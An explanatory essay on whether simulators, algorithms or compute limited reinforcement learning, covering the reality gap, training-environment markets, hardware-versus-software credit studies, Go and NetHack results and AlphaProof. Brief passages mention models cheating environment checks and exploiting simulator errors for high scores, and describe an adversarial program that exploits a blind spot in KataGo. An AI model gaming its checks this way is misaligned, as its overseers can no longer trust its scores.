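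*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024), a Cambridge doctoral thesis on learning from fixed records of past behaviour, describes a related problem. Jeen trained programs to reach targets in a simulated maze using only such records. As the records got smaller and poorer, the standard method predicted higher rewards for itself, although it performed badly. In another test, Jeen removed every leftward movement from the record. The standard method overrated the moves it had never seen and reached neither of two targets, while a version that marked down unfamiliar moves reached both. The maze is a toy problem, and the fix shows that a better algorithm can compensate for some gaps in the data. But the standard method failed in the way the arithmetic predicts, by preferring actions it had no evidence about.

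Jeen argues more broadly that engineers can learn a simulator from data when they can't write one, but that it will be only approximately correct and may be badly wrong about situations outside the data. The available real-world datasets are usually small and repetitive, and often leave out something important about the situation. Jeen therefore considers a mismatch between training and use inevitable.

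The reality gap is the loss of performance that follows when developers take a policy trained in simulation and use it in the world:

*G*(*π*) = *J*_sim(*π*) − *J*_real(*π*)

Here *J*_sim and *J*_real are the policy's average scores in the simulator and in reality. The gap between them depends on the policy as well as the simulator. A policy that grips firmly may work on any towel, while one that relies on an exact value for friction fails when a towel's friction differs. Engineers have narrowed the gap for some physical skills, including driving and drone racing.

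Researchers mostly use the term for robots, but training with simulated people or proxy scores causes similar losses in performance. The Hanabi programs that failed with unfamiliar partners had a simulator that modeled the cards perfectly but other players very poorly.

### The dispute over training environments

RL researchers use the word "environment" for everything outside the learner, including the simulator, the tasks and the reward. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo (2020) argued that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a person, put too much weight on compute and algorithms and too little on environments. Ngo contrasted the easy paths hypothesis, that many environments would push a sufficiently powerful learner towards general intelligence, with the hard paths hypothesis, that such environments are rare and most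 learners get stuck with narrow skills.

Ngo thought the history of AI gave some support to hard paths. Researchers had repeatedly picked a task that seemed to demand general intelligence, such as chess, Go or StarCraft, then built a program that could do nothing else. Neural networks learn what their training rewards, so a program that practises Go learns to play Go. On this reading, the famous game programs were narrow because of the games, and their narrowness is weak evidence about the algorithms.

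Human evolution produced mathematicians even though nobody designed our ancestors' surroundings to do so. Ngo replied that this apparent counterexample proves only that at least one suitable environment exists, because anyone able to ask the question must have come from one, however rare they are. Ngo also imagined giving another species as many neurons as humans have, with no added weight or energy use, and letting its brain evolve for a hundred million years while its body stayed the same. Ngo expected that most species would still never do advanced mathematics, because many have little use for language or no limbs that can handle complex tools.

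No one can run that experiment, and readers can easily share or reject Ngo's intuition about it, so the practical examples are more useful. Ngo expected flexible tool use to be very hard to simulate, since even the best video games of 2020 fell far short of simulating it. Ngo also suggested that a program might need thousands or millions of example theories before it could learn to produce new scientific theories.

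Gwern disagreed in a comment on the post. He wrote that nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a simulator that applied the rules correctly. Programs struggled with hard Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge, and more Atari games would not have helped them. OpenAI's Universe, a 2016 platform, had failed even though it offered programs a huge collection of games and websites. GPT-3's training had ended before it had used all of the available text once. Gwern doubted that many RL researchers would say their biggest problem was running out of environments to solve.

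His Go example is a strong objection to the claim that a perfect simulator is enough. Programmers could simulate Go perfectly for decades before AlphaGo, and their programs still lost to good amateurs for much of that time. But nearly all of his examples already ran on a computer, and looking only at such problems will never turn up one that failed for lack of a simulator. Universe is also less clear evidence than it seems. It had plenty of tasks, but programs had to operate it through a live screen in real time, which made it slow.

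Ngo answered that progress on existing environments was not the issue, and asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much compute and algorithms from ten years in the future. In mathematics they would, since they could generate problems and check proofs. For towel folding or negotiation, they would first have to build something to train on. Because the answer differs between domains, it could help explain why progress has been uneven.

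Ngo accepted that the case for environments as the bottleneck was much weaker for 2020 than for the coming decades, which the post was mostly about. Because of GPT-3, Ngo also thought the environment mattered less than the post had suggested. GPT-3 had acquired a wide range of abilities just by predicting text that nobody had designed to teach them.

### OpenAI's robotics team

OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020 and confirmed the decision the following summer. The team was known for a robot hand trained in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who had led the team, said it had expected to go very far with RL and data it generated itself, but had been held back by a shortage of data, which other fields had in plenty.

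This testimony is useful because it comes from people who had tried the AlphaZero approach on a physical task, with money and skilled engineers behind them. A good enough simulator would have given them all the data they wanted. But Zaremba was explaining a decision that was partly about business. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, and moving researchers to language models made sense even if robotics was progressing reasonably fast. He also thought the approach was missing some components, which could mean better algorithms or something like pretraining. His account shows that self-generated experience fell short of what the team needed, but not whether the cause was a bad simulator or an inefficient learner.

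### The market for practice environments

AI companies now pay for environments in which language models can practise office work and programming. A typical one might contain a working copy of a shopping site, a task such as returning a broken kettle, and an automatic check that the return went through. Since the job consists of using software, a copy of that software can serve as the simulator. Writing realistic tasks is harder, as is writing checks that a model can't pass by cheating.

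*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how much AI companies could spend on such environments. OpenAI might spend around $30 billion in total in 2025, and Anthropic around $6 billion. If companies of that size put 5% of their spending into environments, the total could easily reach $1 billion. That would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, or ten million at $100 each, roughly the cost of an hour of a software engineer's time.

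The essay also compares the cost of building an environment with the cost of training a model on it. A long attempt at a hard programming task might cost between ten cents and a dollar in compute, and a model might make 100 to 1,000 attempts, so training on one environment would cost $10 to $1,000. It could be reasonable to spend a similar amount on the human labour of building it. These figures are all guesses from 2025.

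The spending supports the simulation explanation up to a point. Companies with enormous computers and many of the best researchers in the field still pay people to build practice environments for their models. However, supporters of the algorithmic explanation can cite the same fact. A new employee learns the company's accounting system in a few weeks without practising on thousands of artificial copies of it. If a model needs a separate practice environment for every kind of office task, perhaps it lacks a general ability to learn, and the market exists to work around that weakness.

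Redwood Research mainly disputes the more optimistic argument that AI companies had scaled up RL with poor environments, so progress would jump above its previous trend once they obtained good ones. It doubts this because the companies had been improving their environments all along. Those improvements probably produced much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so the trend already includes them. A steady trend is the sum of many advances that seem enormous to the people working on them, and progress would slow down without the next one.

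The essay considers several ways this could be wrong. Companies might have started to take environments seriously only recently, but the effort would then be diverted from other work that was nearly as valuable. Models might start building good environments themselves, but Redwood expects that to happen gradually, with models helping human engineers long before they can do the job alone. Companies might also stop making mistakes in their biggest training runs, but even a fourfold gain in effective compute would be worth only about half a year of progress.

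This is a persuasive argument against a sudden jump, although the essay allows for one if somebody finds a far better way to make environments. It doesn't count against the view that environments limit progress. If much of the progress in 2025 came from better environments, worse ones must have held models back before. Redwood is also writing mainly about software engineering, where there is no physics to simulate and tests provide much of the score. A billion dollars would buy many copies of office software, but it is much less clear what it would buy for training a robot to fold towels.

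### Silver and Sutton

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the most influential people in RL, now disagree about whether simulation is the way forward. Silver, a former student of Sutton's, led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. In April 2025 they published a paper together on what they called the "Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, it called for systems that learn from their own experience instead of human knowledge and keep adapting for months or years. Each has since founded a company on a different version of that idea.

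Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Three of the new cofounders had worked with Silver on the StarCraft program AlphaStar. The fullest public description of the plan is *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors. They say that Ineffable will use no pretraining or human data, and that its agent will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". A job advertisement, Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*, also indicates that the company intends to build its own worlds.

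AlphaGo Zero, the investors' main evidence, practised in an exact copy of the game it would later play. The investors write that it reached an Elo rating above 5,000 without human games, compared with about 3,700 for the version of AlphaGo that had started from them. This shows that a program can do without human examples when the simulator is perfect, but it is weak evidence of what happens with an imperfect one.

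Huang and Lin hope that such a system could derive the laws of physics from first principles and rediscover language, but the simulator would limit what it could find. AlphaZero found strategies that follow from the rules of Go, and a program in a simulated universe could likewise find surprising consequences of the laws that engineers had written. It could not discover a law of nature that they had left out. Similarly, a group of agents might invent a language, but they would not rediscover English.

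A more plausible route is to train an agent in many simulated universes with different laws, so that it learns to investigate an unfamiliar one. It could then apply that skill to ours. The plural in the job title would fit this plan, though a job title is very weak evidence.

Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, the venture capital firm that also backs Silver, they apply the big world hypothesis to simulators as well as agents, since the world is far more complex than either. An agent's picture of the world can only be approximate, so the agent has to keep correcting it. They call synthetic data, which a program generates in place of real data, "a big mistake".

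The hypothesis implies that an agent may need to keep learning even if the world never changes. For example, a delivery robot might be able to remember only 100 of a city's 10,000 streets. Its best policy is to remember the streets near its current location and overwrite them when it moves to another district, so it never finishes learning even though the streets stay the same. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal account. It notes that earlier treatments imposed explicit limits on the agent, such as a cap on its memory, and that these limits can be arbitrary. The paper instead treats the agent as a computation embedded in its environment.

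Simulators can still be useful even if the big world hypothesis is true. No flight simulator reproduces the whole atmosphere, but pilots learn a great deal in them. A simulator only has to be right about the things that affect the task, and for some tasks those are few. Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they keep converging, learned simulators might eventually become good enough for most purposes.

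To prove his case, Silver would have to show that an agent trained without human data can do something useful outside its simulator. High scores in the simulator would not show this, since an agent can earn them by exploiting the simulator's errors. The agent would also have to handle more than one kind of task. If engineers have to build a new simulator for each task, Ineffable will have replaced the difficulty of collecting human data with that of writing simulators.

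Learning without a simulator is slow. At one interaction per second, the 18 million interactions that Hilton and colleagues calculated for StarPilot would take almost seven months of continuous running. A thousand robots that shared their experience could collect them in five hours, but Sutton and Javed want a single mind that runs on 20 watts. That would require an algorithm that learns far more from each experience than today's do and doesn't forget old skills. Sutton's doubts about simulators therefore lead him back to the algorithmic explanation.

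The two approaches could be compared directly in a warehouse where the packaging changes every few months. One robot would keep learning on the job. An identical robot would not, but engineers would regularly update its simulator and retrain it. If the second robot kept up at a similar cost, learning on the job would be unnecessary for that work, however big the world is. If it kept falling behind because the engineers couldn't tell which details of the new packaging mattered, the result would favor Sutton's argument.

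## What each explanation predicts

A simple model shows how weak algorithms, scarce compute and poor simulation can each put a task out of reach. Suppose a method needs *N* episodes to learn a task, each episode costs *c* to simulate, and the developer has a computing budget of *C*. The task is within reach if

*N* × *c* ≤ *C*

and the simulation is faithful enough. Better algorithms lower *N*, faster simulators lower *c*, and better hardware raises *C*. The model is only an illustration, since real programs improve gradually and don't suddenly succeed at the *N*th episode.

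A method that needs ten million one-hour episodes would take about 1,140 years to train if it ran them one after another in the real world. A simulator that runs at 10,000 times real speed would cut this to about 42 days. An algorithm that needs a tenth as many episodes, ten computers working in parallel, or a simulator ten times as fast would each reduce the time further, to about four days. Someone who knew only that training time had fallen from 42 days to four couldn't tell whether the algorithm, the hardware or the simulation had improved.

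Improving the other factors can't make up in this way for a simulator that leaves out something the task depends on. If the layers of a simulated towel never stick together, a program that practises for 42 years will be no better prepared for a damp towel than one that practises for 42 days.

### Why the factors are hard to separate

In practice, a change in one factor often changes another. *N* has fallen quickly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites Dorner's finding that the sample efficiency of the best deep RL methods doubled every 5 to 18 months on Atari games and simulated physical tasks. Over five years, the slower rate means a tenfold gain and the faster one a gain of about 4,000 times. But some methods achieve this by doing more computation per episode. BBF, the Atari program that learns from each stored experience many times, needs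 less play but more computation per hour of play, so *N* × *c* falls by less than *N* does.

The method also depends on the simulator. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, list things a learner can do only in software: practise in many copies of the environment at once, return to any earlier situation, and try several actions from exactly the same point. In their test on a small arcade-style game, PQN, a recent RL method, learned much more slowly with one copy of the game than with 128. In another test, a program that they moved to random situations during early training learned a better policy than an ordinary version, and kept its lead after the moves stopped.

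A program that loses its simulator may therefore also lose part of its learning method. AlphaZero is an extreme case, since it searches by using the rules of the game to simulate moves. If it failed at a physical task, one engineer could blame the missing simulator and another could blame the algorithm for needing one, and both would be describing the same fact.

### Three tests

The cleanest way to compare the explanations is to change one factor and hold the others fixed. Researchers can change the method, add compute, or provide a simulator for a task that previously had none. The table shows what should happen after each change in a domain where progress had been slow, if only one explanation were true.

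| What changes | If algorithms were the limit | If hardware was the limit | If simulation was the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method | The new method succeeds with the same compute | The new method gains little | Scores may rise in the simulator, but not in the world |
| The compute | The old method levels off well short of the goal | The old method reaches the goal | Scores may rise in the simulator, but not in the world |
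| The simulator | The old method still fails | The old method still fails, unless the simulator takes little compute | The old method succeeds soon afterwards |

The algorithmic explanation would be in doubt if an old method, essentially unchanged, succeeded once it had more compute or a good simulator. OpenAI Five's success with a standard algorithm and more compute is one such result.

A new method that succeeded on a budget developers could have afforded years earlier would be evidence against the hardware explanation. A long run that levels off well short of the goal would be weaker evidence against it. Khatri and colleagues' experiments showed that even rounding error can cause such a ceiling.

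The simulation explanation would be weaker if a task had a perfect simulator for decades and people still could not solve it with any method or computer they tried. It would also be weaker if a robot learned to handle unfamiliar objects well without practising in any simulator, at a cost developers could always have afforded.

No single domain can provide all three tests. Go and mathematics suit the first two rows because they always had exact rules. Even with those rules, programmers struggled with Go for decades. Driving and drone racing suit the last row because engineers had to build simulators for them.

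The tests are also harder to run than the table suggests. A new simulator often arrives with faster chips, and may have been written to use them, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. And "soon afterwards" has no fixed meaning. If a robot learns to fold towels eight years after the first good towel simulator appears, the simulator may have been necessary, but something else must have been missing.

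### Dividing the credit in older software

Several researchers have tried to estimate how much of computing's progress came from better hardware and how much from better algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems in operations research, and machine learning. The basic method was to subtract an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

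Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. The data were consistent with hardware being responsible for half of that, but they were very noisy. One older estimate attributed so much to hardware that it left no room for any improvement in chess software between 1978 and 1989, which Grace considered implausible. In 2008, a Swedish rating list moved to faster computers at the same time as a much stronger program took the lead, so its top rating jumped for two reasons at once. The faster computers seem to have contributed roughly 120 points. The average program on the list gained that much, and the list's top rating rose by about that much more than the top ratings on lists that hadn't changed computers.

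*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes a larger share of the improvement to computing power, from 49% to 94% in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. It also finds that computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve linearly, as Jones found in Hex.

Running old software on new computers and new software on old ones is a more convincing way to measure hardware's share of progress than estimating it from historical records. Ho and colleagues describe such an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on computers of the kind sold in 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on modern computers. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so software and hardware improvements had contributed about equally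 over those 20 years.

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed a similar swap for chess and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version. He wanted to separate the effects of better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. A modern program that needs only 1% of an old computer's power to beat the old champion is better software. If the old program needs 10,000 times a modern computer's power to catch up, part of the difference must come from the modern program's ability to use a large machine.

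A LessWrong user called hippke had already done half of this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). To imitate slower computers, hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program, could examine, and estimated that it would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994. A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* used better speed measurements and moved the date to 1997, the year IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov. In reality, chess programs didn't reach that level on ordinary computers until about 2006, so better software made up for about ten years of hardware progress.

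How much a faster computer helps depends heavily on how many positions the program can already examine. Halving the number Stockfish 8 could examine per move lowered its rating by 14 Elo points when the starting number was 17.5 million, and by 335 points when it was 8,500.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran the opposite experiment. An engine from the 1990s lost all 1,000 games against modern Stockfish, which showed that it was worse but not by how much. hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, while good desktop computers had become about eight times as fast over the same period. Software had therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three.

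The answer is less definite in Elo points. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. That is half the gap between the two versions on an independent rating list, but only 30% of the gap the Stockfish team measured by playing its own versions against each other. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less.

Self-play causes a further problem for these experiments. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a neural-network Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while trying only one line of play per move. Older programs couldn't match this even on large clusters of computers. If a swap measures only the compute used during play, KataGo's advantage would appear to come entirely from software, even though the network gained its skill through training on modern chips. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that took more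 compute to produce than the old program's designers had available, which would exclude nearly everything a program like AlphaZero learned.

### Dividing the credit in language models

Language models have a much shorter history, so Ho and colleagues used statistics instead of old machines. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for how well a model predicts text. In simplified form, its error is

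*L* = *E* + *A* / (*P* e^(*at*))^*α* + *B* / (*D* e^(*bt*))^*β*

where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text and *t* is the year. *E* is the error that no model can avoid, and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are fitted constants. The rates *a* and *b* describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each word of text more valuable. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Even so, the growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better methods had.

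The companies' own choices produced the data and may have distorted the result. In a reply, *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that laboratories decide how much to spend after seeing how good their methods are. A laboratory with an excellent method might invest more because it expects a high return, or less because it's already ahead. Either way, the analysis may attribute the method's gains to compute, or the reverse. Whitfill generated artificial data in which methods improved by 45% a year, then applied the same kind of analysis. The estimate was 16.5% when better methods were paired with more data, and 93% when they were paired with less. A rough comparison with controlled experiments suggests that Ho and colleagues' rate could be about nine times too high, though Whitfill warns that the two may differ for other reasons.

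In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models and removed improvements made since 2012, one at a time and in combination. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times by 2023, but the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7 times, which is higher because some improvements made others partly redundant.

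They found most of the missing gain by training larger models. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM, from 2017 onwards. At the low end of their experiments, the Transformer matched the LSTM's performance with about an eighth of the compute. At a stricter standard of performance, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer, and extrapolating to the amounts of compute common in 2017 raised this to about 77 times. Extrapolated to 2023, the efficiency gain from all the improvements together was about 3,360 times. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between larger networks and more text.

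This is a long extrapolation, so a small error in the measured trend would grow considerably. The largest model trained had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by modern standards, and the experiments tested neither RL nor better training data. But the Transformer's advantage grew with scale within the measured range, which makes any fixed division of credit doubtful.

Suppose a new method multiplies effective computing power by 8 on a small computer and by 77 on one that is 1,000 times as powerful. Moving from the old method on the small computer to the new method on the large one then multiplies it by 77,000. There are two equally correct ways to divide this gain. If we count the method first, it accounts for a factor of 8 and the computer for the remaining 9,625. Counting the computer first attributes a factor of 1,000 to the computer and 77 to the method.

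*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) handled this by averaging over every order in which the factors could have arrived, and found that algorithms had been about as important as compute in image recognition. In the example, this average would credit the method with a factor of about 25, which is a reasonable compromise but not the factor anyone would observe on either computer.

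Tests that change only the method or only the amount of compute can miss a gain that requires changing both. A researcher who tries a new method with little compute may see a small improvement and conclude that algorithms don't matter much, while one who gives an old method more compute may see its performance level off and conclude that hardware doesn't matter much. To detect the combined effect, they would have to test both the old and new methods with small and large amounts of compute.

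These studies provide little evidence about simulation, because chess programs have always had the exact rules and language models in pretraining predict existing text without a simulator. Grace's physics simulations are the one partial exception. Hardware accounted for roughly half of their improvement, so even a fall in *c* is partly due to better chips. The studies do weaken any claim that hardware alone, or algorithms alone, explains progress in computing, since both made large contributions in almost every area studied.

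### Researchers choose problems they expect to solve

Grace warned that the best-known algorithms may be the ones that improved fastest. The measured progress of SAT solvers, for example, depends on how the test problems were chosen. Solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions, where the organisers chose the problems in advance. One researcher later picked a set of problems to illustrate progress, including one that solvers hadn't finished after 3,000 seconds in 1994 but solved in a hundredth of a second two years later. A reader of Christiano's post made a similar objection to chess, since a problem has a long record of steady improvement only if nobody found a way to solve it in one leap.

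The same selection bias affects the history of self-play. Hassabis, for example, has said that a good simulator is one of his reasons for choosing a problem. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 20 of them have a good simulator, and researchers try self-play only on those 20. If ten attempts succeed, every success on record will involve a good simulator. But we can't tell from this whether self-play would have worked on the other 80 tasks, because nobody tried it on them. The ten failures are more informative, because they show that a good simulator isn't sufficient, but researchers are less likely to publish them.

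Engineers are also more likely to build a simulator for a task with well-understood physics, and a company is more likely to pay for one if a product seems close. Drone racing is easier to simulate than towel folding, for example, because a drone touches only air, while a hand folding a towel is in constant contact with something that changes shape. If a program masters drone racing soon after engineers build a simulator, the simulator may be the reason, or drone racing may have been an easier task to begin with. Comparing results on the same task before and after the simulator appeared would remove much of this doubt, as would choosing the tasks in advance and counting the failures.

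Selection has also shaped the methods. Vandergrift and colleagues describe how researchers who want good benchmark scores have a strong incentive to use tricks that work only in software, such as parallel copies. Dreamer, a program that learned to play Minecraft, practised in 64 copies of the game at once, although its designers suggested that its abilities could help robots learn in the real world. After years of this, the best-known RL methods are those that do well in simulators. Their poor results elsewhere may mean that learning without a simulator is very hard, or that few researchers have seriously worked on it.

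## Domains that always had a perfect simulator

A video game is its own simulator, and a proof checker applies the rules of logic as strictly as a Go program applies the rules of Go. If AI was slow to master video games or formal proofs, an inaccurate simulator can't be the reason. Researchers must have lacked a good enough method, enough compute or, in mathematics, enough suitable problems to practise on.

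### Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, an explorer searches an underground temple for treasure. To score the first points, the player has to climb down ladders, swing on a rope, jump over a rolling skull and reach a key, and any mistake on the way can kill the explorer. DeepMind's DQN learned 49 Atari games in 2015 and beat a professional games tester at many of them, but it scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge.

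In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues added a reward for curiosity. They created a neural network *f* with random parameters that never change, and trained a second network *f̂* to predict its output for each screen *s* that the program saw. The bonus was the prediction error:

*b*(*s*) = ‖*f̂*(*s*) − *f*(*s*)‖²

The second network predicts well on screens it has often seen and badly on new ones, so the program earns a larger bonus for going somewhere new. The standard algorithm PPO averaged 8,152 points with this bonus and 2,497 without it, while an average human player scores 4,753. Both versions had the same amount of practice, about two billion frames, which is roughly ten times as many as DQN had. In Pitfall!, another Atari game with rare rewards, PPO failed to score with or without the bonus.

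Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues got much further with Go-Explore. Their program kept a list of the places it had reached, with a saved copy of the game for each. It repeatedly restored one of these saved games, explored at random from there, and added any new places to the list. Once it had found a high-scoring route, it trained a policy to follow the route reliably even when conditions varied slightly. It averaged over 43,000 points. When the researchers also gave it details such as the explorer's position and the current room, it averaged 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

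Atari emulators could save and restore games long before Go-Explore. Since the simulator hadn't changed, Go-Explore's success is strong evidence that the earlier methods were the limiting factor. Go-Explore only works in a simulator, though, because a robot can't return to a saved moment in the real world.

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is harder. Every game takes place in a new dungeon with about 50 levels, death is permanent, and a win usually takes tens of thousands of turns. The map is drawn with text characters, so a computer can run the game very quickly. An open competition in 2021 accepted both programs that learned to play and programs that followed hand-written rules, but none won the game. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), by Ulyana Piterbarg and colleagues, reports that the hand-written bots achieved more than four times the median score of the learned ones. The best bot,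 AutoAscend, had explicit rules for when to fight, eat, pray and retreat. Piterbarg and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate AutoAscend from billions of recorded moves, but larger networks and more data alone didn't close the gap.

Language models are trained on guides written by NetHack players, but this didn't help them much at first. In late 2024, Davide Paglieri and colleagues tested several models on BALROG, a collection of games, and the best got only about 1.5% of the way through NetHack by the benchmark's measure. Some models' answers identified rotten food as dangerous to eat, but the models ate it during play. GPT-6 Astra is two years newer than those models, and its results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it would do considerably better.

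NetHack is weaker evidence against the hardware explanation than Montezuma's Revenge. No published attempt at NetHack has used as much compute as OpenAI Five used on Dota 2. Dota 2 also looked too long for ordinary methods until OpenAI tried them at scale.

### Blind spots in Nim and Go

In Nim, a children's game, two players take turns removing matchsticks from several heaps. On each turn a player takes any number of sticks from one heap, and whoever takes the last stick wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901. Write the size of each heap in binary and add up the 1s in each column. The player about to move is losing exactly when every column has an even number of 1s, or in symbols,

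*h*₁ ⊕ *h*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *h*ₖ = 0

where ⊕ combines the heap sizes column by column, giving 1 for an odd number of 1s and 0 for an even number. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 sticks are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. Each column has two 1s, so the player about to move loses against correct play. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7, the last column has three 1s, and removing one stick from any heap wins.

The best move is known for every position, so Bei Zhou and Søren Riis could check exactly how well AlphaZero-style programs learn the game. According to a summary by Queen Mary University of London, where Riis works, such programs can succeed on small boards but miss winning moves in many positions despite heavy training. On larger boards, their predictions are close to random guesses.

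In Nim, seeing only part of the position gives no clue about who is winning. If each heap has between 0 and 7 sticks, chosen at random, the player about to move is losing in one position out of eight. Someone who counts every heap except one still knows only that the chance is one in eight. In Go, a strong position in one corner is a good sign even if the rest of the board is hidden. AlphaZero can start with rough evaluations like this and let search improve them, but in Nim the network's evaluations are useless until it has learned the whole rule.

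A cheap calculator can apply Bouton's formula, so neither hardware nor simulation explains this failure. A large enough network might learn the rule with enough training, but needing that much compute for a children's game would itself be a flaw in the method. A language model can avoid the problem by recalling the formula from its pretraining.

Self-play also leaves blind spots in the games where it has been most successful. The Go program KataGo learned in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a version of KataGo that was no longer learning. The second program used at most 14% as much training compute as KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

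The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the attack and, without a computer's help, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program.

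Two copies of KataGo rarely build such rings against each other, so the program had little practice with them. KataGo's developers added some to its training, and in 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: training KataGo against a series of new attackers, and replacing its network with a different design. All three gave some protection against the old attack, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against them, respectively.

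Minimax theory implies that Go has a strategy no opponent could exploit, but KataGo's training didn't find it, even with a perfect simulator and a great deal of compute. KataGo still beats everyone who plays ordinary Go, so this hardly matters for most purposes. But a program can play very well against its own copies and still have weaknesses that those games never expose, which is a problem for tasks where a rare mistake does serious harm.

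### Proof checkers before language models

Computers have been able to check mathematical proofs since the late 1960s, when the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn designed Automath, a language for doing so. The most widely used system today is Lean, which Microsoft began developing in the early 2010s. A small part of it, the kernel, checks every step against basic axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The kernel has been written in several programming languages, so an error in one version is unlikely to occur in the others.

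Proving a theorem in Lean resembles a one-player game. The position is a list of statements still to prove, called goals. A move, called a tactic, proves a goal or replaces it with simpler ones, and the player wins when no goals remain. There is no chance or hidden information, and nobody can dispute the result. But the number of possible moves is unlimited, and a player who makes no progress may never lose, so a failed attempt shows little about what went wrong.

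Researchers tried something close to AlphaZero's method on theorem proving almost as soon as AlphaZero appeared. In 2018, Cezary Kaliszyk, Josef Urban and colleagues built a prover that chose its steps by Monte Carlo simulation and learned from its earlier attempts. On problems it hadn't seen, it found over 40% more proofs than an untrained version allowed the same number of steps. This was a large gain for automated proving, but the program was still far from matching mathematicians. It used simple decision trees instead of a large neural network, and much less compute than AlphaZero, so its limits could have come from either the method or the hardware.

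Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI provided better evidence in 2020 with GPT-f, a language model that wrote proofs for a checker called Metamath. A model with about 700 million parameters, trained only on formal proofs, proved about 32% of the theorems held back from training, and one less than a quarter of its size proved 29%. Pretraining the larger model on web pages and mathematical text raised its score to about 43%, a considerably larger gain than the one from the increase in size. Further training on proofs that the model itself had found raised the score to 56%.

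### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, combines pretraining with AlphaZero's search and RL. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025. It works in five steps:

1. **Pretraining.** A network with three billion parameters reads about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then studies about 300,000 proof steps that people wrote for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
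2. **Translation.** A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, usually in many versions, for a total of some 80 million statements. Some translations are wrong, but they still make usable exercises because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove any precise statement.
3. **Proof search.** For the current goals, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search explores the most promising ones. Some tactics split a goal into several parts that all need proof, and the search judges such a tactic by its hardest part.
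4. **RL.** Lean checks the results. Each successful proof or disproof becomes training material, and because every tactic costs one point, the network learns to prefer short proofs. The improved network then returns to the search.
5. **Practice on variants.** For a problem that it can't otherwise solve, a language model writes many variants, such as special cases and simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof then repeats the RL step on these variants and the original problem together, often for days.

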